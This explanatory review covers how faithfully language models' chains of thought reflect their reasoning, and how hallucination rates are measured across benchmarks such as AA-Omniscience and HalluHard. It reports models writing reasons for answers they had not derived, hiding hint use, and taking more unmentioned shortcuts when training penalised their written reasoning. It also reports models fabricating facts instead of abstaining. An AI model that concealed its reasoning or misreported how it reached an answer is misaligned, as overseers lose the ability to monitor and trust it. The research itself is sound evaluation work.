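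Cox and colleagues ran a similar test without hints. They gave five models yes-or-no tasks and, just before the written reasoning began, used a probe to predict the final answer. They scored the probe by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so guessing would score 0.5. On the anachronism task and a task about acceptable social behaviour, every model's probe scored at least 0.98. On logical deduction, where written reasoning improved accuracy the most, scores ranged from 0.69 to 0.88. The models apparently worked out more of the answer in the text when the task was hard to do without it.

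A probe could be picking up something that only correlates with the answer. To check, the researchers pushed the models' internal activity in the direction the probe had found. This often reversed the answer, and the reasoning changed to match. In one case, a model accepted an implausible sentence about sport after writing that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In other cases, models stated true facts but drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them. These examples show that a model can easily produce reasons for an answer it hasn't derived. They are weaker evidence that the original answers were fixed in advance, because the researchers applied the push at every token of the response, not only at the start. The five models are also small, and in a reasoning model the push changed few answers.

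In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They stopped each chain of thought at many points and tried to predict the final answer from there. They used a probe, made the model answer immediately, as in Lanham and colleagues' test, and used another language model to check whether the text so far had indicated an answer.

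On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions that mostly require recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the beginning, long before the text indicated a choice. In one response, R1 wrote that it needed to recall what "New World Order" meant and went through all four options three times, although the probe's confidence in the final answer had been over 90% from the first step. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and mostly improved together, which suggests that R1 was working out the answer as it wrote. GPT-OSS-120B showed the same difference between the two benchmarks, though less clearly.

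Boppana and colleagues call the first pattern performative reasoning, though the name may understate a little what the models are doing. A model with a strong first guess might still check the alternatives, and the probe would give the same result if that check confirmed the guess. On a question about Python, R1 first favoured an option that was correct only in an older version of the language. It identified the difference during its reasoning and changed its answer, so stopping early would have kept the mistake.

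The researchers also counted the points where a model backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation. In responses where the probe stayed above 90% confidence throughout, R1 had about 20 of these per 1,000 steps, compared with 45 in other responses. The paper's summary says they occur "almost exclusively" when the model's beliefs shift, which overstates a difference of about two to one. The change in belief sometimes came before the text about it and sometimes after.

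### Measuring how information flows

Most of these tests need a suitable hint, edit or pair of questions. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* tries to define faithfulness so that researchers can measure it on any task. It divides a response into the prompt P, the chain of thought C and the answer A, and sets three requirements:

- **Sufficiency:** the chain of thought determines the answer. Formally, H(A | C) is low, where H is the uncertainty that remains about A once C is known.
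- **Completeness:** the prompt says nothing more about the answer once the chain of thought is known. Formally, I(P; A | C) ≈ 0, where I is the extra information that P gives about A.
- **Necessity:** changing the chain of thought changes the answer.

A chain of thought fails the first requirement if it is vague. It fails the second if a hint changes the answer but not the written reasoning, and the third if the model would have given the same answer whatever the text contained.

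To measure sufficiency, the researchers give the chain of thought to a separate model and measure how certain that model is of the answer. For completeness, they block the answer from drawing directly on the prompt and measure how much the answer probabilities change. For necessity, they do the same with the chain of thought. They also measure completeness and necessity using gradients, which estimate how sensitive the answer is to small changes in each token. If most of the sensitivity is to tokens in the chain of thought, the answer probably depends on it.

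They validated the measures with a hint test on two models. Judge models found that Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. The sufficiency and gradient measures ranked the two models in that order. The necessity measure that blocks the chain of thought reversed the order, so the researchers don't rely on it alone. But with only two models to compare, a useless measure would have an even chance of ranking them correctly.

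A chain of thought could also meet all three of the definition's requirements without showing where its numbers came from. When Claude 3.5 Haiku worked backwards from the user's 4, it wrote a cosine of 0.8 and then 5 × 0.8 = 4. That text determines the answer, and the prompt adds nothing to it. If the model used the written 0.8 in its next step, changing it would change the result. The framework can show that information passed through the written reasoning, but not that the reasoning accurately describes where that information came from.

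Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, apply a similar idea to individual steps. They map which earlier steps logically support each later one, then measure what share of the model's dependence on earlier steps falls outside that support. A high share means the model relies on connections that the text doesn't show. Across mathematical and multi-hop questions, a higher share at the answer went with greater uncertainty about the answer. The share was only weakly or inconsistently related to whether the answer was right, so a correct answer is little reason to trust the written reasoning.

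### Informative without being complete

Some researchers think these tests are too strict. The evaluation group METR replied to the Anthropic results in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). METR accepts that not everything in a chain of thought should be taken at face value, but asks whether the text contains enough information for developers to monitor models in practice. It suggests thinking of the chain of thought as a scratchpad for long or complicated tasks, rather than as a story about the model's reasoning. A model that can't do a task without the scratchpad has to write the important steps there.

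METR repeated Anthropic's tests with modifications and found that the models' chains of thought were almost always faithful when using the clue required complex reasoning. It also built a detector that could usually identify whether a model had used a clue, even when the chain of thought didn't mention it.

Other results fit the scratchpad view. Lanham and colleagues' model relied most on its written reasoning for algebra, Cox and colleagues' probes were least accurate on logical deduction, and R1's text kept pace with its internal state on the harder science questions. These results suggest that a chain of thought is better evidence about a long calculation than about a quick judgement.

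A semantic shortcut is a quick judgement. A model can associate "Hamlet" with "Shakespeare", or copy a professor's answer, without writing out any steps. The chain of thought is therefore least dependable for shortcut errors, where it would be most useful to know whether the model followed the steps.

Judging faithfulness in general is harder than looking for one specific thing, as METR's detector did. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested detection methods on five sets of responses from a Qwen3 model. A judge model that read only the text averaged about 58%, where guessing would give 50%. A classifier that used the model's internal activity averaged about 75%.

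### What happens when training penalises the text

An informative chain of thought may stop being informative during further training. In the Anthropic study, reinforcement learning taught models to exploit hints for reward, but according to Young, their chains of thought mentioned this less than 2% of the time. Rewarding the final answer does not train a model to disclose how it reached that answer.

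Penalising what a model writes in its reasoning can make that reasoning a less reliable record of how it reached its answer. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google described a training run in which it accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts (ways of getting around a task, not semantic shortcuts in particular) to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed fell by 61%, but the share that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone reading only the chains of thought might therefore have wrongly concluded that the training had worked. Google gives the accident as an example of why it doesn't penalise written reasoning.

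## Does more reasoning reduce hallucination?

A chain of thought can improve an answer even if it is a poor record of how the model reached that answer. On the Rosencrantz question, a model that first writes down the name of the play can use it to find the author. It can also check a candidate against the question and find that Hamlet is not a minor character in *Hamlet*. If it has already written "Shakespeare", it can still correct that before giving its final answer.

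More reasoning can also increase hallucination. A longer response contains more claims, any of which can be false. An early mistake also becomes part of the text that the model continues from, so a model that misidentifies a play as *Hamlet* will go on to name Shakespeare as its author, a valid inference from a false premise. And a model that has learned to finish its reasoning with an answer may produce one even if the reasoning gave no basis for it.

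### How errors add up

Suppose an answer needs ten steps, and a model gets each one right 98% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all ten are right is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. With 34 steps, it is about 50%.

Checking can improve these odds. If the model rereads each step and fixes half of its mistakes, the chance that a step is right rises from 98% to 99%, and the chance that all ten are right rises to about 90%. But if checking also introduces errors into 1% of the correct steps, the gain disappears, because accuracy per step falls back to about 98% (0.98 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.5).

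Real errors are also rarely independent. If the ten steps always succeed or fail together, all ten are correct 98% of the time, because the errors are concentrated in a few questions. Correlation between a step and its check, however, makes checking less useful. A model that associates Hamlet with Shakespeare may make the same association when it checks the step and correct nothing, leaving the chance that all ten steps are correct at 82%.

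Being right 82% of the time is a large improvement for a model that would otherwise guess right 40% of the time, but worse for one that would otherwise recall the answer 95% of the time. This may be why more thinking cut Claude's errors on TrapQA by about three quarters but didn't help Gemini, which made few errors to begin with.

### More answers, and more wrong ones

The question became prominent in April 2025, when the *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* reported that o3 hallucinated about twice as often as the earlier o1 on PersonQA, a set of questions about people. The first two columns of figures below are OpenAI's. The other two follow from them if OpenAI's figures are shares of all the questions, which isn't explicit in the card.

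| Model | Right | Hallucinated | Neither | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 25% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 36% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 57% |

OpenAI explained that o3 makes more claims overall, so it gets more right and more wrong. This is consistent with the table, where o3 answered about 29 more questions out of 100 than o1, getting 12 more right and 17 more wrong. o3 scores higher when only correct answers count, but if a point were subtracted for each wrong answer, o1 would lead 31 to 26.

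OpenAI expected o4-mini to do badly because small models know less, but said that more research was needed to explain the results. On SimpleQA, a larger set of short factual questions, the difference in hallucination rate between o1 (44%) and o3 (51%) was smaller than on PersonQA. PersonQA is internal to OpenAI, and Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, could not find more details about it.

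The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because o1 is also a reasoning model. It shows that a newer reasoning model can answer more often without being reliable enough to justify the extra answers.

### Questions that have no answer

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning more directly in *AbstentionBench*, a collection of 20 datasets in which the right response to some questions is to abstain, for instance because the question has a false premise or leaves out something essential. For example, no one can calculate a dog's dose of a drug at 5 mg per kilogram without knowing the dog's weight. For maths and science, they took ordinary problems and deleted everything before the final question.

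Two open reasoning models abstained on the unanswerable questions an average of 24% less than the ordinary models they were built from. Abstention fell even in maths and science, where reasoning models are strongest. The reasoning models often invented the missing information.

They also cut off the reasoning of one of the reasoning models, s1.1, at different limits from 512 to 4,096 tokens. With more tokens, it solved more of the answerable problems, but its abstention did not improve on one set of unanswerable maths problems and got worse on another. This is better evidence about the effect of length than a comparison of long and short responses, because hard questions tend to produce both long reasoning and mistakes. But the results for o1 at different effort settings were mixed, so the pattern may not hold for every reasoning model.

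The models' reasoning often expressed uncertainty that their final answers ignored. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly finds that reasoning models register internally that a problem is unsolvable but fail to abstain. A system prompt describing when to abstain helped both kinds of model, which suggests that some of the failure is a habit of answering rather than an inability to detect missing information.

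The 24% figure is weak evidence about the effect of reinforcement learning, since both reasoning models had learned by imitating written reasoning. Kirichenko and colleagues found more relevant evidence in Tülu 3, a series whose developers released a copy of the model after each stage of training. Abstention mostly improved in the earlier stages, then fell after reinforcement learning on maths and on instructions that a program can check. A weakness of all these results is that a small Llama model judged the responses. It agreed with human labels 88% of the time on a sample of responses from GPT-4o and an ordinary Llama model, but the sample included none from reasoning models.

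### What reinforcement learning does to "I don't know"

*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Song, Shi and Zhao, 2025) tested four small models before and after reinforcement learning on about 40,000 competition maths problems. Every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know. On a set of unanswerable word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave that reply 30% of the time before training and 8% afterwards. Refusals fell in all four models, although none had refused often before training.

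In one example, the task is to find the number erased from a row of consecutive positive integers, given that the rest average 35 7/17. In the original problem, the row starts at 1, so the answer is 7. Without that detail, the trained model made up the assumption that there were 18 numbers and correctly calculated 37 from it. That answer fits the average if the row runs from 27 to 44, but 7 also fits, and nothing in the question favours either.

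The incentive to guess explains this result. Every training problem had an answer, so "I don't know" never earned a reward. Song and colleagues therefore replaced 10% of the problems with unanswerable versions and rewarded only "I don't know" on those. The table shows the effect on Qwen2.5-7B.

| Test | Ordinary training | With 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable word problems, refused | 1% | 81% |
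| Unanswerable factual questions, refused | 1% | 94% |
| GSM8K (school maths), right | 90% | 88% |
| AMC 2023 (competition maths), right | 55% | 47% |

The training used only maths, but its effect carried over to factual questions, so Song and colleagues conclude that the models learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge. The evidence doesn't quite support this, because all the factual questions in the test were unanswerable, and the tests of answerable questions were almost all maths. A model that had learned to say "I don't know" to everything except a well-formed maths problem would get the same results.

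The repair also worked poorly on the smallest model, which refused only 4% of the unanswerable word problems. Another model, o3-mini, wrote the unanswerable problems. Two of the researchers checked a sample and found that 87% met the criteria, so some of the training may have rewarded refusing problems that have an answer. This might explain part of the lost accuracy.

So reinforcement learning can teach a model either to guess or to abstain, depending on which problems it includes and what it rewards. The survey by Wang and colleagues also reports that training with both worked examples and reinforcement learning improved performance on factual questions, while either method alone led to severe hallucination.

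### Newer models

OpenAI's later results suggest that the rise on PersonQA was not an inevitable cost of reasoning. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from the time of GPT-5, gives the share of factual claims that were wrong when models could search the web:

| Model | Wrong claims | Responses with a major wrong claim | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
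| GPT-5, thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| GPT-5, main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

The reasoning model o3 was no more reliable here than GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length. The thinking version of GPT-5 made almost as many correct claims per response as o3, with less than a third as many wrong ones, so a model can make more claims without making more errors. But thinking may not account for all of its advantage over the main version of GPT-5, because the two are different models and better use of search would also produce such an advantage.

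OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra makes substantially fewer factual errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, particularly at very low reasoning settings. Much of the gain must therefore come from something other than longer reasoning. However, the test used conversations in which users had reported an error by an earlier model. Because these conversations were selected for earlier models' mistakes, a new model would probably do better on them even if it were equally error-prone overall.

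A second figure for Astra is hard to use. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, initially gave hallucination rates of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for Sol on an internal benchmark. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI changed these to 2% and 9.4% within hours, and later changed them again. The benchmark also may not concern facts about the world. OpenAI lists it under alignment, and says elsewhere in the post that Astra was three times less likely than Sol to misdescribe its own capabilities, which matches the original rates.

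### Checking the steps in chemistry

All of these results concern final answers. *Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2026) looks at false claims inside the reasoning. Chemistry suits this because a program can check many of the claims exactly, such as whether a molecule contains a carboxylic acid, a particular small group of atoms.

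Their checker works in three stages:

1. It uses fixed rules to find the chemical groups that the reasoning mentions.
2. It looks for each group in the question, in the molecule the model gave as its answer, and in the reference answer if there is one.
3. It counts the claim as fabricated only if the group appears in none of them.

That is a lenient standard. A model that gets the wrong molecule and describes it accurately has fabricated nothing.

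Li and colleagues tested four released reasoning models on twelve kinds of task, such as generating a molecule from a description or identifying the ingredients needed to make it. Even the most faithful model fabricated about one claim in seven. Fabrication was also common when the final answer was correct. When Chem-R, a chemistry model, turned descriptions into molecules, 41% of its answers were exactly right, but about 31% of those came with at least one fabricated group.

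A model can make a false claim in its reasoning and still answer correctly because it often doesn't use the claim. Li and colleagues took 669 right answers and replaced a true group with a false one, either in Chem-R's reasoning or in the question. Changing the reasoning made 5% of the answers wrong, while changing the question made 41% wrong. The reasoning did have some effect, since swapping in the reasoning for a different molecule made about 30% of right answers wrong in a related test. But the ten-step calculation assumes that the answer depends on every step, and here it evidently didn't depend on many of the statements about groups.

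The researchers also followed one line of models through training:

| Stage | Fabricated claims |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, before chemistry training | 34.7% |
| After training on worked chemistry examples | 22.1% |
| After reinforcement learning on answers (Chem-R) | 22.6% |
| After reinforcement learning on grounded steps | 4.3% |

Reinforcement learning on answers made almost no difference, which is unsurprising because that reward ignores the reasoning. The last stage used a different one:

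reward = 0.1·F + 0.4·A·C + 0.4·(1 − H/100) + 0.2·G

- **F** is for using the right format.
- **A** is the score for the answer, and **C** is 1 if the reasoning contains no fabrication and 0 if it does. One invented group therefore costs the model all its credit for a right answer.
- **H** is a combined hallucination score from 0 to 100.
- **G** rises with the number of true groups the reasoning names, up to five, and falls with the share that are false. Without it, a model could avoid fabrication by saying nothing.

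The fair comparison is the drop from 22.6% to 4.3%, because the model that fabricated one claim in seven was a different model. Task performance did not fall.

The length of a model's reasoning didn't by itself determine how much the model fabricated. Among the four released models, those that reasoned longer tended to fabricate more, and the one that reasoned longest fabricated the most. But that model was apparently the only one of the four without special training in chemistry, so a lack of knowledge could explain its result just as well. Training a model on grounded steps left its reasoning about as long as before but cut the share of fabricated claims to about a fifth of what it had been. A longer text has room for more false statements, but the share of its statements that are false depends on what the model knows and what its training rewarded.

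The 4.3% may make the model look somewhat better than it is. It comes from a single training run, and the same program gave the rewards and did the final scoring. That program recognises only certain ways of naming a group. One of the researchers confirmed 249 of 257 claims the program had picked out, but nobody counted the claims it missed, and a model might learn to phrase its claims in ways the program doesn't catch. The trained model also wrote its complete answer within the reasoning more often, in 22% of responses instead of 14%. Li and colleagues suggest that it may be settling on a molecule early and then describing it, which would keep the claims true without making the reasoning any closer to a derivation of the answer.

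### Training against shortcuts

Rewarding true steps requires a way to check them. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models*, instead try to find the training examples that teach shortcuts and give them less weight. Their method, SART, uses each example's gradient, which describes how training on that example would change the model's parameters. Two signs count against an example:

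- **Poor alignment (A).** The change points in a different direction from the change that a separate set of shortcut-free examples would produce. A runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction.
- **Concentration on the answer (R).** A large share of the change comes from the words of the final answer, and little from the reasoning before it.

With the settings that Cao and colleagues chose, the score and the resulting weight are

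S = max(0, 0.3 − A) + max(0, R − 0.5)

weight = e^(−3S)

An example with A = −0.1 and R = 0.7 scores 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, so it gets about 17% of its normal weight. SART also edits the gradients of suspicious examples. If a gradient aligns poorly with the direction of the shortcut-free examples, SART removes the part that lies along that direction. This makes sense when the gradient points the opposite way, but when A is between 0 and 0.3, the gradient points weakly in the right direction and SART removes the useful part.

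In one of the three test tasks, the model must say whether two numbers add up to at least 10, and the shortcut is to check whether the first number is at least 5. In training, 70% of the examples followed the shortcut rule. On questions where the shortcut fails, a model with ordinary training averaged only 19.4% accuracy across the tasks, and SART raised this to 87.9%. The best alternative on this measure reached 54.6%, although Cao and colleagues compare SART with one that reached 47.7%. Another of their tables lists SART at only 74.2% with the same settings.

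These tests were very small. The model had 3.2 million parameters, about a two-thousandth of the size of the small models in the other studies here, and each task had 2,000 artificial training examples. SART also had 500 examples per task that followed only the true rule, and the comparison doesn't include simply adding those examples to the training data. For most real questions, nobody has a set of examples known to be free of shortcuts. It is still unknown whether the method would stop a large model from answering "Shakespeare" because it saw "Hamlet".

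### Which tasks benefit

The effect of more reasoning depends mostly on what the model lacks.

| Task | Effect of more reasoning | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Combining or checking facts the model knows | Often a large reduction in errors, with little left to gain for models that rarely err | TrapQA |
| Calculations and multi-step problems with an answer | More right answers | Kirichenko and colleagues' tests with different token limits |
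| Recalling a fact the model never learned | No obvious way to help, and a risk of turning an abstention into a guess | PersonQA, though it compares different models |
| Noticing that a question has no answer | Often no better or worse, unless training rewards abstention | Kirichenko and colleagues; Song and colleagues |
| Keeping the reasoning itself free of false claims | Depends on whether training checks the claims | Li and colleagues, in chemistry only |

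The evidence is most limited for the models people now use. The studies of unanswerable questions mostly tested open models from 2024 and early 2025, and OpenAI's results for Astra cover conversations chosen because earlier models made errors in them. None of this work varies only the length of a current frontier model's reasoning and tests it on both answerable and unanswerable factual questions. Without both kinds of question, it is hard to tell whether a model has become more accurate or more willing to guess or refuse.

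## Why do published hallucination rates disagree?

Published hallucination rates for OpenAI's GPT-5 range from about 1% to 81%. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) cites the lowest rate, which is for the GPT-5 family on LongFact, a test of long answers about well-documented topics. In OpenAI's chart of ChatGPT traffic, GPT-5 with thinking got 4.5% of its claims wrong. *HalluHard* reports 64.8% for GPT-5 with thinking on its own benchmark, and *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) reports 81% at high reasoning effort. All four figures could be correct, because the evaluations count different kinds of error, divide by different totals, and use questions of very different difficulty.

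### What the errors are divided by

Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 80 | 40 |
| Wrong | 16 | 18 |
| Abstained | 4 | 42 |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 16% | 18% |
| Wrong, as a share of answers given | 17% | 31% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 80% | 30% |

Model A gives fewer wrong answers than Model B and twice as many right ones, but its rate in the last row is far higher because that row is the share of wrong answers among only the questions a model didn't answer correctly. Model A was wrong on 16 of its 20 such questions, while Model B abstained on most of its 60.

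This is a reasonable way to measure a tendency to bluff, but the rate can rise when a model improves. If Model B learned the answers to 30 of the questions it had abstained on, it would have 70 right, 18 wrong and 12 abstentions. Its rate in the last row would double from 30% to 60% with no more wrong answers than before. Its errors as a share of answers given would fall from 31% to 20%.

The choice of denominator makes a similar difference to real results. On PersonQA, o3's hallucination rate rises from 33% to about 80% if its errors are divided only by the questions it didn't answer correctly, rather than by all questions.

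### AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The original version had 6,000 short questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources, removed or reworded ambiguous ones, and tested them on models from several developers to make sure they were hard. Models must answer without looking anything up, and are told to answer only if confident because abstaining is better than being wrong.

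A judge model then puts each answer into one of four groups. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, which is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. An answer of 24.8 is correct, 25 is partially correct, 28.0 is incorrect, and "I'm not certain" counts as not attempted. The two main measures are

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

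net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

The hallucination rate therefore uses the last row of the table above. The net score is the scoring rule for a confidence target of 0.5, since a wrong answer loses as many points as a right answer gains.

When the benchmark launched in November 2025, GPT-5 at high effort answered 39% of the questions correctly. Its hallucination rate was 81%, meaning that it gave wrong answers to 81% of the remaining 61%, or about 49% of all questions. Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of 26%, and Jackson and colleagues classed it as more reliable. But it answered only 16% of all questions correctly and about 22% incorrectly, so it gave more wrong answers than right ones.

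The net score has a weakness too. A model that always abstained would score 0, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models tested at launch.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which came out in October 2026, removed questions that had become too easy. It has 3,000 questions, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. In the November results, Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest effort setting had the best net score (67) and the best accuracy (79%). The difference implies that it was wrong on about 12% of all questions, which makes its hallucination rate roughly 57%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%.

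Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, describes 4.2% as Carbon's rate "on factual questions", but the denominator excludes the questions it answered correctly. Voss also reports that Carbon answered at least 45% correctly, so the 4.2% applies to at most 55% of the questions. Carbon was therefore wrong on no more than about 2.3% of the total, which is lower than the article suggests. The low rate doesn't mean that Carbon knew the most. Its net score was no higher than 64, the third-best result, so it can't have answered more than about 66% correctly.

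A model that stores few facts can also get a low rate by abstaining often. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had the third-lowest rate in the November results, at 8%. In an earlier set of results from Artificial Analysis, the similarly small MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, at 1%. Models of this size store few obscure facts, so these two probably abstained on most of the questions.

### HalluHard

HalluHard tests models on long answers. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. A language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions based on the conversation so far. Each question includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

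Outside coding, the grading has three steps:

1. A language model extracts claims that come with a citation, and Fan and colleagues sample up to five from each response.
2. The system searches the web for the cited source and reads its full text, including PDFs.
3. A judge model checks whether the reference is correct and whether the source supports the claim. If either check fails, the claim counts as a hallucination.

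The full-text check catches errors that are easy to miss. For example, one claim cited SimpleQA as covering "time-sensitive knowledge". The reference was accurate, but the SimpleQA paper says its answers should not change over time.

The table shows hallucination rates with and without web search.

| Model | Search | Law | Research | Medical | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | No | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
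| Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2, thinking | No | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| GPT-5.2, thinking | Yes | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved Claude's average hallucination rate but didn't lower GPT-5.2's rate on legal questions. On research questions, search cut the share of claims with a bad reference from 38.6% to 7.0% for Claude and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2. But the cited source still didn't support 29.5% of Claude's claims and 51.6% of GPT-5.2's. Fan and colleagues point out that the models couldn't open PDFs from their search results, so they may have been describing papers they had found but not read.

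The averages mix two units. In coding, the judge marks a whole response as a hallucination if it contains even one invented package or function. The other three columns give the share of claims that are hallucinated.

These rates are far higher than those on LongFact for several reasons. The material is more obscure, and half of the research questions come from papers with only 5 to 30 citations. A true claim with the wrong source counts as a hallucination, although the same claim would be marked correct on a short-answer test. Mistakes also carry over between turns, since 3–20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared later in the conversation.

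The format of the questions also affects the rates. Fan and colleagues wrote 350 short questions as a comparison, and models abstained much more often on these than in long answers. They tended to abstain when the short questions were about artworks and papers that don't exist, and to make mistakes when they were about real but obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suspect that models learn enough about obscure items in training for a guess to seem worthwhile. Claude 3.5 Haiku's error about Andrej Karpathy followed a similar pattern.

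The 30.2% for Claude with search is roughly the chance that a detailed, cited claim about difficult material fails a strict check, not the overall share of its claims that are false.

### Asking the same question again

Most of these benchmarks pose each question only once, so they can't show whether a model would give the same answer again. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests consistency on tasks that people find easy, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. This Google DeepMind benchmark, released in November 2026, has 544 prompts grouped into families of four similar prompts. Its strictest score is the share of families in which a model answers all four prompts correctly on every attempt.

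The top five models got 96–98% of single attempts right. They all scored 100% when one success per family was enough, but averaged 85.8% when every attempt had to be right. The highest score under that stricter rule was 92.4%, which *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) attributes to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

Part of this fall is arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time (0.97⁴). The strict score is still useful to someone who wants to automate a task and can't check every result. But it isn't a hallucination rate, because 73% of the wrong answers were in visual perception. A model that misreads the colour of a letter in a neon sign doesn't lack a fact about the world, and it isn't necessarily answering from an association.

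Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, is testing consistency on questions that matter to the public. Its staff asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. For Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report, they annotated the responses to 22 questions by hand, on subjects that included voter ID and asylum support. They scored five qualities:

- **Factuality:** whether the claims are accurate and represent the evidence properly.
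- **Transparency:** whether the chatbot cites good sources and expresses uncertainty.
- **Timeliness:** whether the information is current.
- **Consistency:** whether the answer stays materially the same over time and when the wording of the question changes.
- **Civic responsibility:** whether answers on democratic questions are balanced and avoid spreading misinformation.

Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main falsehoods behind the more sensitive questions. But some answers presented outdated information as current, and several gave the rules for one part of the UK as if they applied to all of it. A short-answer benchmark would probably miss the second error, since a rule that holds in England is still a fact. With only 22 questions, the report is more useful for identifying kinds of error than for estimating how common they are.

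### When the grading is wrong

Judge models make mistakes, and these distort low rates more than high ones. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 10% of sound claims and misses 10% of hallucinations. A model with a true rate of 60% would get a measured rate of 58%. A model with a true rate of 5% would get 14%, nearly three times the true rate.

To check their judge, Fan and colleagues had two postgraduate students label more than 120 claims. The judge agreed with the students on 97.0% of references but only 87.9% of decisions about whether the source supported the claim. An older method that read only search snippets agreed with them on 81.8% of support decisions. The students agreed with each other on 92.5% of those decisions, so some of the judge's disagreement with them comes from cases that are hard for people too. The sample covered only ten responses, all to research questions, so the judge's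 accuracy on law and medicine is unknown.

Changing the judge can also change the scores. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) switched the judge for AA-Omniscience to GPT-5.6 Luna and updated three other tests. Most models' scores on the company's overall index changed by less than a point, and the largest rise was 2.7 points. The index combines many tests, so a small change in it could hide a larger change in a model's hallucination rate. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* describes how the company Vectara, which has ranked models on hallucination since 2023, developed a new judge for summaries because of the limits of existing detectors.

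Sometimes the reference answer is wrong. Fan and colleagues report that an estimated 3% or so of SimpleQA's questions have errors. GPT-5 with thinking and web search scored 95.1% on it, so these errors could account for more than half of the remaining 4.9%. At that level, SimpleQA can hardly distinguish a very good model from a perfect one.

### When the questions are unrepresentative

If test questions leak into training data, a model may know those answers without knowing much else about the subject. Artificial Analysis checked for this by comparing scores on its published and private questions. Across 86 models, net scores averaged 0.2 points lower on the published questions, so there is no sign that publication helped. This is good evidence as of October 2026, but the answers could still leak into later models' training data. For HalluHard, by contrast, Fan and colleagues wanted source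 material that the models had probably seen in training, so they chose papers and guidelines available by 2023.

Benchmark developers also select questions because models fail them. The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam rejected any question that a leading model could answer, which is why the first scores were so low (University of Sydney, 2026). *HalluWorld* (2026) reports results for a hard subset of 12 test conditions, chosen because at least five models hallucinated 20% or more of the time. This selection keeps a benchmark useful as models improve, but the resulting rates apply to the selected questions, not the subject as a whole.

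In Humanity's First Exam, Kelly and colleagues similarly kept an opening prompt only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four attempts and the failure was surprising. The best model still failed on roughly one in thirteen families of questions built from these prompts. Rojas describes this as "roughly one in thirteen easy questions", but the rate for easy questions in general is presumably much lower.

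The choice of models for this filter can also affect the ranking. Two of the five came from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. If models from the same developer share weaknesses, the filter would have selected fewer questions that OpenAI's models find difficult. That might have helped OpenAI take the top two places, although nobody has tested this.

### Which comparisons hold up

Comparisons are most reliable between models that answered the same version of a benchmark, with the same judge and the same access to search. Even then, choosing a model takes at least two numbers. On AA-Omniscience, Claude Fable 5.2 has the higher net score, so it is the better choice if a wrong answer does no more harm than a right answer does good. Gemini 4 Carbon is better if a wrong answer does more than about four times as much harm as a right answer does good, even if Carbon answers only 45%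 of the questions correctly. Between those points, the choice depends on Carbon's exact accuracy.

HalluHard is well suited to measuring how much search helps a given model, but small differences are hard to interpret. GPT-5.2's hallucination rate on legal questions was 28.8% at low reasoning effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high, so search may not have caused the two-point rise seen when it was available.

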